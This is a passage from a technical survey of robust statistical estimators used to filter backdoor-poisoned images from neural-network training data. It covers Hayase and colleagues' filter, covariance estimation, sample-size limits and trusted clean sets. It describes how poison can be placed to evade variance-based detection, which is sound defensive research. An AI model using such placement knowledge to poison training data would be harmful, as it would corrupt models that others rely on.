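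This is good evidence of a limit, but it doesn't cover every algorithm. *Low-degree* tests, a related method, predict difficulty from matching moments, and *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) shows that the prediction can be wrong for a similar problem. The lower bound also doesn't apply in Huber's model, where the attacker only adds points and a polynomial-time algorithm achieves error of order ε. The algorithm filters until only a few directions show excess variance, then searches those directions by brute force and uses the ordinary mean in all the others. At a poison rate of 5%, the disputed factor √log(1/ε) is only 1.7, so it makes little difference to a defender.

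The better rates in the table require the clean data's variance to be known, or at least equal in all directions. Otherwise, according to Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, filtering and reweighting achieve only the √ε rate, even for data with light tails. Statistical-query bounds suggest that a fast algorithm needs on the order of at least d² points to improve on that rate. With about d²/ε² points of Gaussian data, the defender can also estimate the covariance, whiten the data, and get nearly the better rate.

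### Faster and more practical versions

Lai, Rao and Vempala found another polynomial-time method at about the same time, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016). Their algorithm removes extreme points and then splits the space in two. In the half of the directions with the smallest variance, the bad points cannot have moved the mean far, so the algorithm accepts the ordinary mean there. It then repeats both steps on the other half. Twelve halvings reduce 4,096 dimensions to one, and the errors add up to an extra factor of about √log d.

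These first algorithms were hard to use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) reports that a direct implementation of the original filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues centred the projections on the median instead of the mean, and adjusted the cutoff by binary search until the filter removed a fraction between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the points. In tests on Gaussian data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% contamination, the modified filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the clean points alone, while the errors of pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The tests used 100,000 to 400,000 points, far more than an image class usually has.

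The filter can be slow when the dimension d is large. If the attacker spreads the bad points over d perpendicular directions, the filter may have to find the directions one at a time, which takes d rounds of about nd time each, or nd² in total. The best alternative before 2019 took time proportional to nd/ε⁶, and at ε = 0.05 the factor 1/ε⁶ is 64 million. Dong and colleagues replaced the single direction with the QUE score, which weighs many directions at once, and cut the number of rounds to a power of log d. The total time is nd up to logarithmic factors, roughly the time needed to read the data. The error rates match those in the first and third rows of the table, up to logarithmic factors in the sampling error. The algorithm needs only an upper bound on ε, though a loose bound worsens the error.

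In November 2026 Oliveira and colleagues still described this as the fastest method. Their own algorithm doesn't require knowledge of how heavy the tails are, which earlier filters use to set their thresholds. It caps the weight of any one point, then repeatedly finds the top eigenvector and shifts weight away from high-scoring points until the largest variance is nearly as small as the cap allows. If the covariance is known or equal in all directions, the algorithm reaches the best rate for whatever moments the data has. Its sampling error depends on the total variance of the clean data instead of on d, so directions in which the data hardly varies add little error.

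The guarantee requires the trimmed fraction, which is slightly larger than ε, to be below one third. Above that threshold, reweighting can return an answer arbitrarily far from the best one, and the experiments showed the same threshold. An attack with 2,500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones has ε = 1/3, so the trimmed fraction is already too large.

Another recent improvement applies when the mean has only a few nonzero entries. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves error close to ε on such sub-Gaussian data using a number of points that grows with the number of nonzero entries and only logarithmically with d. It would help with network features only if their clean mean is close to sparse after some known shift.

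These theorems guarantee little for a class of 5,000 images, because their constants are so large. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) gives the constants for another fast estimator, by Depersin and Lecué. The theorem requires at least 300 blocks of data per bad point, so with 5,000 images it allows at most 16 poisoned ones. Even with a single feature, its error bound would exceed 13,000 standard deviations. The proved version of the practical filter has smaller constants. For data with variance at most 1, it stops once the top eigenvalue is below 9, which lets 5% of the points lie 13 units from the rest and move the mean by 0.65. The evidence for using these filters on real features therefore has to come from experiments.

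### Bad points that stay in

A filter can estimate the mean well without finding every bad point. If 5% of the points form a clump 4 units from the clean mean, the variance in that direction is 1.71. A filter with a variance threshold of 2 therefore stops immediately, keeps all 250 bad points, and returns a mean that is off by only 0.2.

The filter handles a single cluster of outliers well but may also remove many clean points when the outliers are arranged less favorably, according to *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via $\ell_0$ Minimization* (2020). When Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues added noise to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, their covariance filter removed most of the noise, but also the data of some real people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and such a small group looks much like contamination.

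For this reason, the robust filter of Hayase and colleagues keeps only the two estimates and scores every point in the class again, rather than treating the points discarded during estimation as its list of poisoned images. The clump at distance 4 wasn't removed during estimation, but it still lies 3.8 units from the estimated mean, so a later score can detect it.

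## Estimating the clean covariance from contaminated data

The mean filter works on whitened data, and whitening needs the clean covariance. The same kind of filter can estimate that too, because a covariance is itself a mean. If the clean points are centred at zero, then

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

where xxᵀ is the table of all products of two features. One can write each table out as a long vector and look for the mean of those vectors. They have d² entries, which is 400 for 20 features and almost 17 million for 4,096.

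Length is only part of the difficulty. To spot bad points, the mean filter has to know how much the clean vectors should vary. For products of features, that depends on fourth moments, which are averages of products of four features. A direction in the space of tables is a symmetric matrix A, and the projection of xxᵀ onto it is the quadratic form xᵀAx. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane give its variance as

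$$\mathrm{Var}(x^\top A x) = 2\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a single feature, this says that x² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. So the fourth moments of a Gaussian follow from its covariance, but the covariance is the unknown.

### Starting from an upper bound

An upper bound on the covariance is enough to start. If Σ is at most Σ₀ in every direction, the formula also bounds the variance of every quadratic form. Σ₀ can be twice the covariance of the contaminated data, since bad points can raise a variance by any amount but can hardly lower it.

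After the data is whitened by the initial upper bound Σ₀, the clean points have variance at most 1 in every direction, and their outer products xxᵀ have variance at most 2. The mean filter can therefore use these outer products to estimate the whitened covariance with an error of order √ε. Undoing the whitening gives a new upper bound of about Σ + √ε Σ₀, which is much tighter than Σ₀ if Σ₀ was loose.

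Suppose one feature has clean variance 1 and the poison has raised its measured variance to 50. The first bound is 100. With ε = 0.05 and constant factors set to 1, the next bounds are about 23, 6.2, 2.4 and 1.5. The bounds level off at a relative error of order √ε.

Diakonikolas and Kane then improve the estimate in a second phase. Once Σ is roughly known, so are the fourth moments, and quadratic forms of Gaussian data have tails that fall off exponentially. The filter can therefore use stricter thresholds, which reduces the error to order ε log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, the gain is small at a poison rate of 5%, from 0.22 to 0.15, and proportionally larger at 0.5%, from 0.07 to 0.03.

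### The covariance filter

The version that Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues implemented has a single loop, and whitens by the covariance of whatever points remain:

1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the current points. If any point is extremely far out after whitening by Σ′, remove it and start again.
2. Whiten the points by Σ′ and call the results y.
3. Among all functions p(y) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2 with ‖A‖_F = 1, where tr A is the sum of A's diagonal entries, find the one with the largest average square. For Gaussian data, every such function has an average square of 1.
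4. If the largest average is close enough to 1, stop and return Σ′.
5. Otherwise remove the points for which p(y) lies further from its median than Gaussian tails would explain, and go back to step 1.

This filter uses fourth moments, so it can detect a clump that whitening by a contaminated covariance hides from any method based on variances. In the earlier example of a cigar-shaped cloud, 5% of the points are in a clump 5 units to the side. If the clean mean is zero, the average squared distance across the cigar is 0.95 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, so whitening by Σ′ puts the clump at 5/√2.2 = 3.4. The function (y² − 1)/√2, with y measured across the cigar, has an average square of 3.0. Its value is 7.3 at the clump and about −0.6 at a typical clean point. A cutoff just below the clump's value removes all the poisoned points and almost no clean ones, and the next Σ′ is close to the clean covariance.

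The cutoff in the proved version is far less strict. It never removes a point whose score is within 10 log(1/ε) of the median, which is 30 at ε = 0.05. A tight clump holding 5% of the points can't score above about 13, no matter how far away it is, because moving it farther out also inflates Σ′. The theorem assumes a sufficiently small ε, and 5% is too large with these constants. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues therefore tuned the cutoff by binary search, as they did for the mean, and found that this was especially important for the covariance.

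### When the mean is unknown

The covariance filter needs data centred at zero, and the mean filter needs whitened data. Subtracting points from each other gets around this. Hayase and colleagues describe the procedure that they use on network features:

1. Split the points into two halves, pair them off, and replace each pair by its difference divided by √2. The differences of clean points have mean zero and covariance Σ, whatever the mean was.
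2. Run the covariance filter on the differences to get an estimate Σ̂.
3. Whiten the original points by Σ̂, run the mean filter on them, and multiply the result by Σ̂^{1/2} to return to the original units.

The drawback of pairing is a higher poison rate, because one poisoned point contaminates its whole pair. The 5,250 images labelled "deer" form 2,625 pairs, of which up to 250 contain a truck, so ε rises from 4.8% to as much as 9.5%.

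### The guarantee and why it is relative

For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues proved that the covariance filter returns, with probability at least 9/10, an estimate with

$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} - I\big\|_F \le C\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

for some constant C, given on the order of d²/ε² points up to logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues base their poison filter on this theorem and the matching bound for the mean.

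The left-hand side measures error relative to Σ. If it is at most η, the estimated variance in every direction is within a factor of 1 ± η of the true variance. Whitening divides by the estimated standard deviation in each direction, so its accuracy depends on the ratio of estimated to true variance. In the cigar example, a relative error of 0.15 puts the estimated variance across the cigar between 0.85 and 1.15, so the clump is between 4.7 and 5.4 standard deviations out after whitening instead of exactly 5.

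An additive guarantee, which bounds the entries of Σ̂ − Σ, would be much less useful. An error of 1% of the largest variance is 1 unit here, as large as the variance across the cigar. If that variance were estimated as 2, the clump would appear only 3.5 standard deviations away. If it were estimated as nearly zero, whitening would stretch the clean points so far in that direction that they obscured everything else.

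Rescaling a neuron's output also leaves the relative error unchanged. When the relative error is small, it equals, up to constant factors, the total variation distance between the true and estimated Gaussians, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A bound on the error in Frobenius norm is slightly stronger than whitening requires, because this norm adds up the errors over all directions.

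Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues tested the filter on Gaussian data with 10 to 100 features and 5% contamination. In one test, all the bad points sat exactly at the centre, where a rule that removes distant points would miss them. These points lower every variance by 5%, which for 100 features gives a relative error of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The sum of the squared features, a quadratic form, reveals them. It averages 100 on clean points with a standard deviation of about 14, so the bad points, which score zero, lie seven standard deviations below the mean. In the larger dimensions, the filter's error exceeded that of the clean points' own covariance by only about 0.0001, while the excess for the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala was between 0.1 and 2. The test with 100 features used 20,000 points, about four times as many as a CIFAR-10 class contains.

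One experiment used European genetic data reduced to 20 dimensions. Without added noise, the top two principal components resemble a map of Europe. Adding noise destroyed the map, and pruning did not restore it, but the filter's covariance estimate mostly did. The data is real, and its size and dimension are roughly what a poison filter handles after projection.

### Other estimators a defender might use

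Statisticians often compare robust estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad points that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong.

The **minimum covariance determinant** (MCD) produced the robust distances in the Italian wine example. It finds the h most tightly packed points, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and uses their mean and covariance, usually scaling up the covariance to compensate for the excluded outer points. For n points with d features, setting h = (n + d + 1)/2 gives the highest breakdown point. With 5,250 points and 20 features, h is 2,635 and the estimator tolerates almost 50% contamination. With 4,096 features, h rises to 4,673 and the tolerance falls to 11%.

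Searching all subsets is infeasible, so the usual algorithm, Fast-MCD, starts from many small random subsets. It computes a mean and covariance from each, keeps the h nearest points, and repeats. At a poison rate of 4.8%, a random start of d + 1 points contains no poison 36% of the time with 20 features, but less than 1% of the time with 100. Later steps may recover from a bad start, but this isn't guaranteed. In tests by Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, a random-subset approximation to a close relative, the minimum volume ellipsoid, got substantially worse as the dimension grew. A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small error. If 5% of the points are poison placed at the centre, MCD keeps them all, and they make up 10% of the half that it uses.

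*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies MCD to the features of pretrained networks. It first reduces their dimension by a random projection to keep the estimation manageable. It then estimates the mean and covariance of a reference class, such as human-written text or unaltered images, and scores new items by their Mahalanobis distance from that class. The paper uses the same method to detect machine-generated text, hallucinations, watermarks and adversarial examples.

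They also use a "cellwise" version of MCD, which discards single entries of a feature vector instead of whole vectors, and they estimate several classes jointly, using a Gaussian model. The last step trains a classifier on the scores of examples labelled normal or abnormal. Someone filtering for backdoors doesn't have those labels, so the results don't show how well MCD would do at that task.

**Tyler's estimator**, which David Tyler proposed in 1987, ignores how far away a point is and uses only its direction. It solves

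$$\Sigma = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_ix_i^\top}{x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}$$

by repeated substitution. It suits any elliptical distribution, however heavy its tails, but needs a known centre and recovers the covariance only up to an overall scale. Its weakness is a cluster. After whitening by the solution, the squared cosines between the points and any given direction must average exactly 1/d. A distant clump has a squared cosine close to 1 along its own direction, so it contributes about ε by itself, and the equation breaks down if ε exceeds 1/d. With 20 features that limit is 5%. The 250 trucks fall just inside it, but even so, a very distant clump of that size would inflate the variance along its direction more than twentyfold compared with the others.

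A **trimmed covariance** drops the points with the largest Mahalanobis distances and uses the rest. If those distances come from the ordinary covariance, trimming fails once ε exceeds 1/(d + 1) because of masking: even a very distant clump of poisoned points then has a smaller Mahalanobis distance than the average clean point. Repeating the trimming from good starting points gives Fast-MCD.

A **shrinkage covariance** mixes the ordinary covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. This makes the estimate more stable when there are few points, and invertible even when there are fewer points than features. It does not protect against poison, since a single bad point can still ruin the estimate. Shrinkage also makes poison harder to detect in low-variance directions, where it tends to lie, because it inflates the smallest variances most. For the cigar's clean covariance, mixing in 10%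 of the average variance raises the variance across the cigar from 1 to 5.95, which reduces the clump's distance from 5 standard deviations to 2.05.

| Estimator | Assumption about the clean data | Breakdown point | Cost | In high dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance filter | Gaussian | A small constant, independent of d | About nd² per eigenvector step, over several rounds | Error from poison doesn't grow, but needs about d² points |
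| MCD | One elliptical cloud | Almost 50% if n is much larger than d | About nd² per step, from many starts | Good starts become rare |
| Tyler's estimator | Elliptical, with known centre | About 1/d | About nd² per round | Small clusters break it |
| Trimmed covariance, one pass | Outliers lie farther out than clean points | At most about 1/d | About nd² | Masking |
| Shrinkage covariance | No outliers | Zero | About nd² | Stays invertible but blurs narrow directions |

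With about 20 features and a few per cent of the data poisoned, MCD is a reasonable alternative to the filter. The other three are risky on their own because backdoor poison often forms the kind of cluster that distorts their estimates.

### Faster algorithms

A literal implementation of step 3 of the filter needs a matrix with d⁴ entries, which is 160,000 for 20 features and 100 million for 100. Hayase and colleagues instead compute the matrix's product with a vector directly from the points, without building the matrix. Each product takes about nd² operations, while building the matrix would take about nd⁴. They find the top eigenvector from a small number of these products. This method made their code several orders of magnitude faster.

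Theorists have reduced the running time further. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation*, estimate that the original filter takes about d⁵ operations when n is of order d². Their algorithm takes about d^3.26, close to the best known time for computing an ordinary covariance matrix from that many points, but its running time also grows with a power of 1/ε. Li and Ye (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time*, put that power at eight, which is a factor of 26 billion at ε = 0.05. Their algorithm removes this factor by adapting the QUE scores that Dong and colleagues developed for the mean.

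Both algorithms achieve a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), and their running time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance. Cheng and colleagues also give a version whose running time doesn't depend on this ratio, but its guarantee is additive, and Li and Ye point out that this guarantee has no meaningful statistical consequence. Speed rarely limits a poison filter working with a few dozen features, because the number of data points, such as 5,000 images in a class, becomes the limit first.

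### Beyond Gaussian data

The filter's thresholds come from the Gaussian formula for fourth moments. If clean features have heavier tails than a Gaussian, some quadratic forms will vary too much even without poison, and the filter will discard clean points.

The method still gives a guarantee under a weaker assumption, although the guarantee is also weaker. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, it achieves an error of order √ε for any distribution whose fourth moments are suitably bounded in terms of its covariance. Only the second phase requires the exact fourth moments.

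To do better, an algorithm has to verify that the higher moments are small in every direction, which is believed to be computationally hard in general. It becomes feasible if the allowed moment minus the actual moment, as a polynomial in the direction v, is a sum of squares, which certifies that the difference is never negative. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that every sub-Gaussian distribution has such a certificate, although many researchers had suspected that some did not. This yields polynomial-time robust covariance estimation with near-optimal error for sub-Gaussian data. For relative error, the data has to be sub-Gaussian after whitening, meaning that the tails in each direction are light compared with the standard deviation in that direction.

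*SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) considers errors well below √ε for sub-Gaussian data. It connects the problem to certifying that no small subset of the points contributes much variance in any direction, a property similar to stability.

These results are far from usable in a poison filter. Sum-of-squares algorithms solve semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over matrices. The matrices here have at least d² rows if written out in full, or 400 rows for 20 features. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the semidefinite programs proposed for robust principal component analysis were already infeasible to solve beyond about a hundred dimensions.

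## Choosing the number of dimensions when examples are few

The guarantee for the covariance filter requires on the order of d²/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and taking ε = 0.05, filtering the deer class using all 4,096 features of the CIFAR-10 network would require 6.7 billion pictures, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 pictures of deer. Projecting the features down to k = 64 dimensions lowers the requirement to about 1.6 million pictures, and k = 20 lowers it to 160,000. 5,000 pictures are enough for only three dimensions. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has 500 clean images per class, enough for only one dimension.

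Filtering an image class this way therefore takes the filter outside the range its theorem covers, although the filter often still works there.

### Where the square comes from

Part of the requirement comes from how the theorem measures error. A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and the theorem bounds their combined error. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart point out that this takes on the order of d² points even with clean data. Whitening only requires the error in each direction to be small. With clean data, on the order of d/ε² points reduce that error to ε. The same number is enough with poisoned data, but the known algorithms that use so few points take exponential time.

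A small example shows why fast algorithms need more data. Suppose the clean points have variance 1 in every direction except a hidden one, where their variance is only 0.4. The attacker puts 5% of the points at ±3.5 along the hidden direction, half on each side, which brings the total variance there back to 1. The covariance matrix now looks the same in every direction, and so do the third moments. Only the fourth moment reveals the hidden direction, where it is about 8 instead of 3. An algorithm with unlimited time can test the exponentially many directions one by one, and order d points are enough to make every test reliable. A fast algorithm has to search the whole table of fourth moments at once, and with far fewer than d² points, sampling noise in the table obscures the difference.

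Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty for statistical-query algorithms, the class their result on the mean also covers. To estimate every variance to within a factor of two, such an algorithm must use either averages so precise that computing one takes nearly d² points, or exponentially many averages. The theorem holds even when the attacker can only add points and the poison rate shrinks slowly as d grows. It limits running time, so it doesn't rule out a slow algorithm that uses order d points.

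Newer results support the existence of this gap. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves that low-degree sum-of-squares programs, among the strongest known tools for such problems, also fail with noticeably fewer than d² points. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives a polynomial-time estimator that controls the error in each direction but still uses about d²/ε² points.

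The requirement is milder if the poison rate is small and a fixed accuracy will do. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates every variance of Gaussian data to within 10% from about

$$\varepsilon^2 d^2 + d$$

points, up to constants and small powers of d. Earlier fast algorithms needed εd². The paper also gives evidence, from low-degree tests, that fast algorithms can't do much better. Once ε falls below 1/√d, the second term dominates and the poison no longer changes how the requirement grows. At ε = 0.05 that covers up to 400 dimensions. For the truck attack, where pairing the images raises ε to as much as 9.5%, it covers about 110.

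The constants in these formulas are too large for the results to be realistic image counts. Even without poison, 10% accuracy in 64 dimensions takes about 27,000 points. Also, nobody runs this algorithm to filter images, and its running time is a high power of the number of points. But the formula suggests that a few dozen dimensions with a few per cent of poison is a much easier case than d²/ε² implies.

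### Why 5,000 images can be enough

The theorem requires a sampling error as small as ε, but a poison filter can tolerate a much larger one. For n clean Gaussian points in k dimensions, the ordinary sample covariance overestimates the variance in its worst direction by a factor of about (1 + √(k/n))². The table compares that error with what the theorem requires.

| Dimensions | Points required by the theorem at ε = 0.05 | Worst overestimate with 5,000 clean points | Worst overestimate with 500 clean points |
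|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 13% | 44% |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 24% | 84% |
| 100 | 4 million | 30% | 109% |
| 4,096 | 6.7 billion | 263% | Covariance not invertible |

With k = 64 and 5,000 images, sampling error could make a clump at 5 standard deviations appear anywhere from 4.5 to 5.6, which is a minor change. The error would be serious without projection, because in 4,096 dimensions the smallest estimated variance would be less than 1% of the true one, and whitening would stretch the clean data about tenfold in that direction.

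Tests on synthetic data also suggest that the theorem overstates how many points the filter needs. In Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues' test with 100 Gaussian features, the filter did well with 1/200 of the points the formula requires.

Another reason, which is harder to measure, is that the lower bounds concern poison in the worst possible position. Someone who changes a pixel in a truck picture chooses the pixel, but training determines where the picture lands in feature space. An attacker who optimised the features directly might do more harm to the estimate.

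Too large a k can still make the covariance filter unreliable. The filter searches over quadratic functions of the features, and k(k + 1)/2 of these are independent. Pairing 5,000 images leaves 2,500 differences. At k = 20 there are 210 independent functions, but from k = 71 there are more functions than differences. For any one difference, some quadratic function will then separate it from all the others, so an unusual value no longer reliably indicates poison.

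### Two ways to choose k badly

Hayase and colleagues centre the class's features and keep the top k principal components, computed with the poison still in the data. Projection cannot increase the Mahalanobis separation ρ, because ρ is the largest gap over all directions and projection only removes directions. Ideally, the projection keeps the directions that separate the poison and drops as many others as possible.

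If k is too small, the dimensions kept may not include the poison direction. Weak attacks are the most likely to be missed this way. With 31 poisoned images instead of 500, the poison adds about a thirteenth as much variance along its own direction, so that direction ranks lower among the components and the defender has to keep more of them to include it.

Filtering can fail when k, the number of dimensions kept by the projection, is too large. Hayase and colleagues attribute these failures to heavy tails in the lower components of the clean data, which distort the covariance estimate when there are few points.

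Two attacks require different numbers of dimensions (k). For a clean-label attack with 500 images altered by a generative network, k should be at most 55. For a two-way pixel attack with 31 images, k should be at least 85. However, the second attack succeeded on only 0.2% of triggered test images before any filtering, so missing its poison would have done very little harm. These results are good evidence that the best k varies, but weaker evidence that a defender needs 85 dimensions to stop a working backdoor.

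Zhang and colleagues apply a random projection before their robust estimate. This avoids having to choose components, but it loses most of the signal here. If the clean data has equal variance in all 4,096 directions, projecting to 20 random dimensions shrinks a separation of 5 to about 0.35.

### Choosing k automatically

The defender can't pick the k that removes the most poison, because that requires knowing which images are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues use a substitute, based on the QUE score, which gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. For each k up to some maximum, they:

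1. Run the whole filter and set aside the 1.5εn points with the highest scores.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the points that remain.
3. Whiten all the points by that covariance, including the ones set aside.
4. Compute the mean QUE score of all the points.

They then choose the k with the highest mean.

If the filter removed the poison, the covariance in step 2 describes clean data, and the poisoned points stand out clearly when they return in step 3. If it missed the poison, the poisoned points inflate that covariance and again don't stand out. In the cigar-shaped cloud with 5% of the points in a clump to the side, the largest variance in step 3 is about 2.5 if the filter removed the whole clump and about 1.5 if it removed the ends of the cigar instead.

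The second figure exceeds 1 because removing extreme clean points also shrinks the covariance of the rest. A few clean outliers in a heavy-tailed direction could raise the mean score in the same way, and the rule might then select a k that includes such a direction. The mean score can also differ little between values of k. In the pixel attack with 31 images, it stayed between about 1.2 and 1.6 over the whole range of k.

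In the experiments, the rule came close to the best possible choice. The table gives the share of poisoned images removed, both on average across the attacks and for the worst attack.

| Choice of k | Mean share removed | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack, chosen with knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Automatic rule | 98.2% | 87.1% |

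The comparison seems to leave out the smallest attacks. Elsewhere in the same work, the filter with this rule removed none of the poison from several attacks with 15 or 31 images, though those attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time. The rule also needs a value for ε, and it multiplies the computation by the number of dimension settings tried.

Quadratic functions begin to outnumber the pairs at k = 71, where the estimate loses its statistical justification. A fixed k = 100 still removed most of the poison on average, so many attacks are obvious enough to be caught anyway.

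### Smaller classes

With 500 images, even 20 dimensions leave errors of up to 44% in some directions, and pairing halves the number of points available to the covariance filter. Filtering can still work on small classes. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPECTRE found all 50 poisoned images in a CIFAR-100 class of 500 in one attack, although it averaged only 66% over nine attacks on that dataset. A more dependable defense needs information from outside the class.

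A shrinkage covariance is one option if the data is clean and its variances are not too unequal. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) fits one to a small set of clean texts and uses it to detect triggered inputs to a deployed language model. Across three datasets, a triggered input scored higher than a clean one about 98% of the time. The score also measures how features change from layer to layer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of shrinkage. The result also doesn't carry over to a training set, where the defender would be shrinking a covariance estimated from contaminated data.

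Hu and colleagues also share one covariance across all classes, which may help more than the shrinkage. If every class varies around its mean in the same way, CIFAR-100 provides 50,000 points for estimating one covariance, instead of 500 for each of a hundred. Pooling also dilutes the poison, so 50 poisoned images that make up 10% of their class are 0.1% of the pool. But the assumption may be wrong. If the pooled standard deviation along the poison direction is twice that of the target class, a separation of 5 shrinks to 2.5. Zhang and colleagues object to assuming a common covariance for this reason. They estimate a shared part and a class-specific part together, but they haven't tried this on backdoor poison.

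Yang and colleagues tested SCAn, a detector that assumes shared variation. On CIFAR-100 it found at least 95% of the poison in six of nine attacks and flagged almost no clean images. In those six attacks, the poison made up about half of the class or more. When the poison made up about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class, SCAn identified the right class in only one of seven attacks. Pooling seems to work well when a class visibly splits in two, but robust covariance estimation was not meant for that case.

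Robust principal component analysis changes the projection instead of the covariance estimate. It finds the main directions of the clean data alone, assuming that clean features lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Hayase and colleagues tried it in place of ordinary components and saw no improvement. To avoid overfitting, they also tried learning the components from one half of the class and projecting the other half, but this did not help either. The robust version could also miss the poison, because a subspace fitted to clean data can omit a direction in which only the poison varies. With ordinary components, the poison's own variance helps bring that direction into the top k.

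### A trusted set of clean images

The remaining option is to have people verify some images. Yang and colleagues use 30 per class, which is too few to estimate a separate covariance for each class even in 30 dimensions. Pooling them across the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 gives 3,000 images, enough to estimate a shared covariance in 20 dimensions to within about 17% in every direction.

Yang and colleagues avoid the covariance. They approximate each training image's features by a weighted average of the features of the 30 clean images in its class, with weights chosen separately for each image. They subtract this average, look for a shift that many of the remainders share, and score each image along it, using clean images to set the cutoff. Their method found more than 98% of the poison in every attack on three datasets and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean images on average. When they subtracted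 the plain average of the clean images instead, the share of poison found on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 77.5%. Detection was worse with very few clean images and stopped improving at around 30 per class.

That amounts to 300 verified images for CIFAR-10 but 3,000 for CIFAR-100, or 6% of its training set. The verification must also be accurate. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that five defences of this type collapsed when less than 1% of their trusted set was poisoned, and that 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. If a tenth of a class is poisoned in that way, 30 images drawn from it at random will include about three poisoned ones, and such annotators would miss two or three of them.

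*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) proposes selecting the trusted set automatically, based on the observation that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples. Across the attacks tested, the method could identify about 5% of a dataset as clean with confidence. If the selection is spread evenly over the classes, that gives 25 images from a 500-image class, close to the 30 that Yang and colleagues need.

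Han and colleagues instead keep any poisoned images that the inspection confirms. Their detector compares each training image with the verified clean and poisoned ones, using features from a network trained on another dataset. Against attacks that make a model misclassify one particular image without any trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The detector requires at least a few confirmed poisoned images, which a defender who only suspects an attack doesn't have. Han and colleagues also found that spreading the verified clean images across classes mattered more than having many of them.

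## Whether network features fit the assumptions

The calculations so far assume that the clean features of a class are independent draws from a single Gaussian. Real features come from a trained network and may not satisfy this assumption. Each step of the filter relies on a different part of it.

| Step | What it assumes about the clean features of one class | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | Bounded variance in every direction after whitening, and stability | A few extreme images account for much of the variance |
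| Covariance filter | Fourth moments like those of a Gaussian | Sparse features and heavy tails |
| Whitening | No direction with almost no variance | Features collapse late in training |
| Score | One cluster, so that outlying images are probably poisoned | A rare kind of clean image forms its own cluster |

The covariance filter has the strictest requirements. The theorem that Hayase and colleagues rely on requires the variance of every quadratic function of the clean features to match the Gaussian value to within a factor of 1 + O(ε). It also requires that the squared length of a clean image's whitened feature vector exceed d by no more than order √d log(d/ε).

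### Sparse features and heavy tails

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero, so their features are non-negative and often mostly zero. Suppose one feature has the same positive value on the 5% of deer images that show antlers, and is zero on the rest. Its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance, is 18, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The covariance filter's test function (y² − 1)/√2 then has an average square of (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5 instead of 1. The figure for the poisoned clump beside the cigar was 3.0, so the filter would rate the antler feature as more anomalous than the poison.

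Projection helps reduce heavy tails because each principal component combines many features. If 100 independent features of this kind contributed equally to a component, its kurtosis would be only 3.15, close to the Gaussian value of 3. But real features are not independent. *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examined three convolutional networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10. In one of the networks, pairs of features were nearly uncorrelated in their normal range but strongly correlated at high values. When features tend to be extreme together, adding them up does not remove the tail.

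They also fitted five standard distributions to the non-zero activations of each filter. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted very poorly, and the longer-tailed Weibull and gamma distributions fitted best. They tested single filters and describe no separate analysis for each class, so the results are only indirect evidence about projections within one class.

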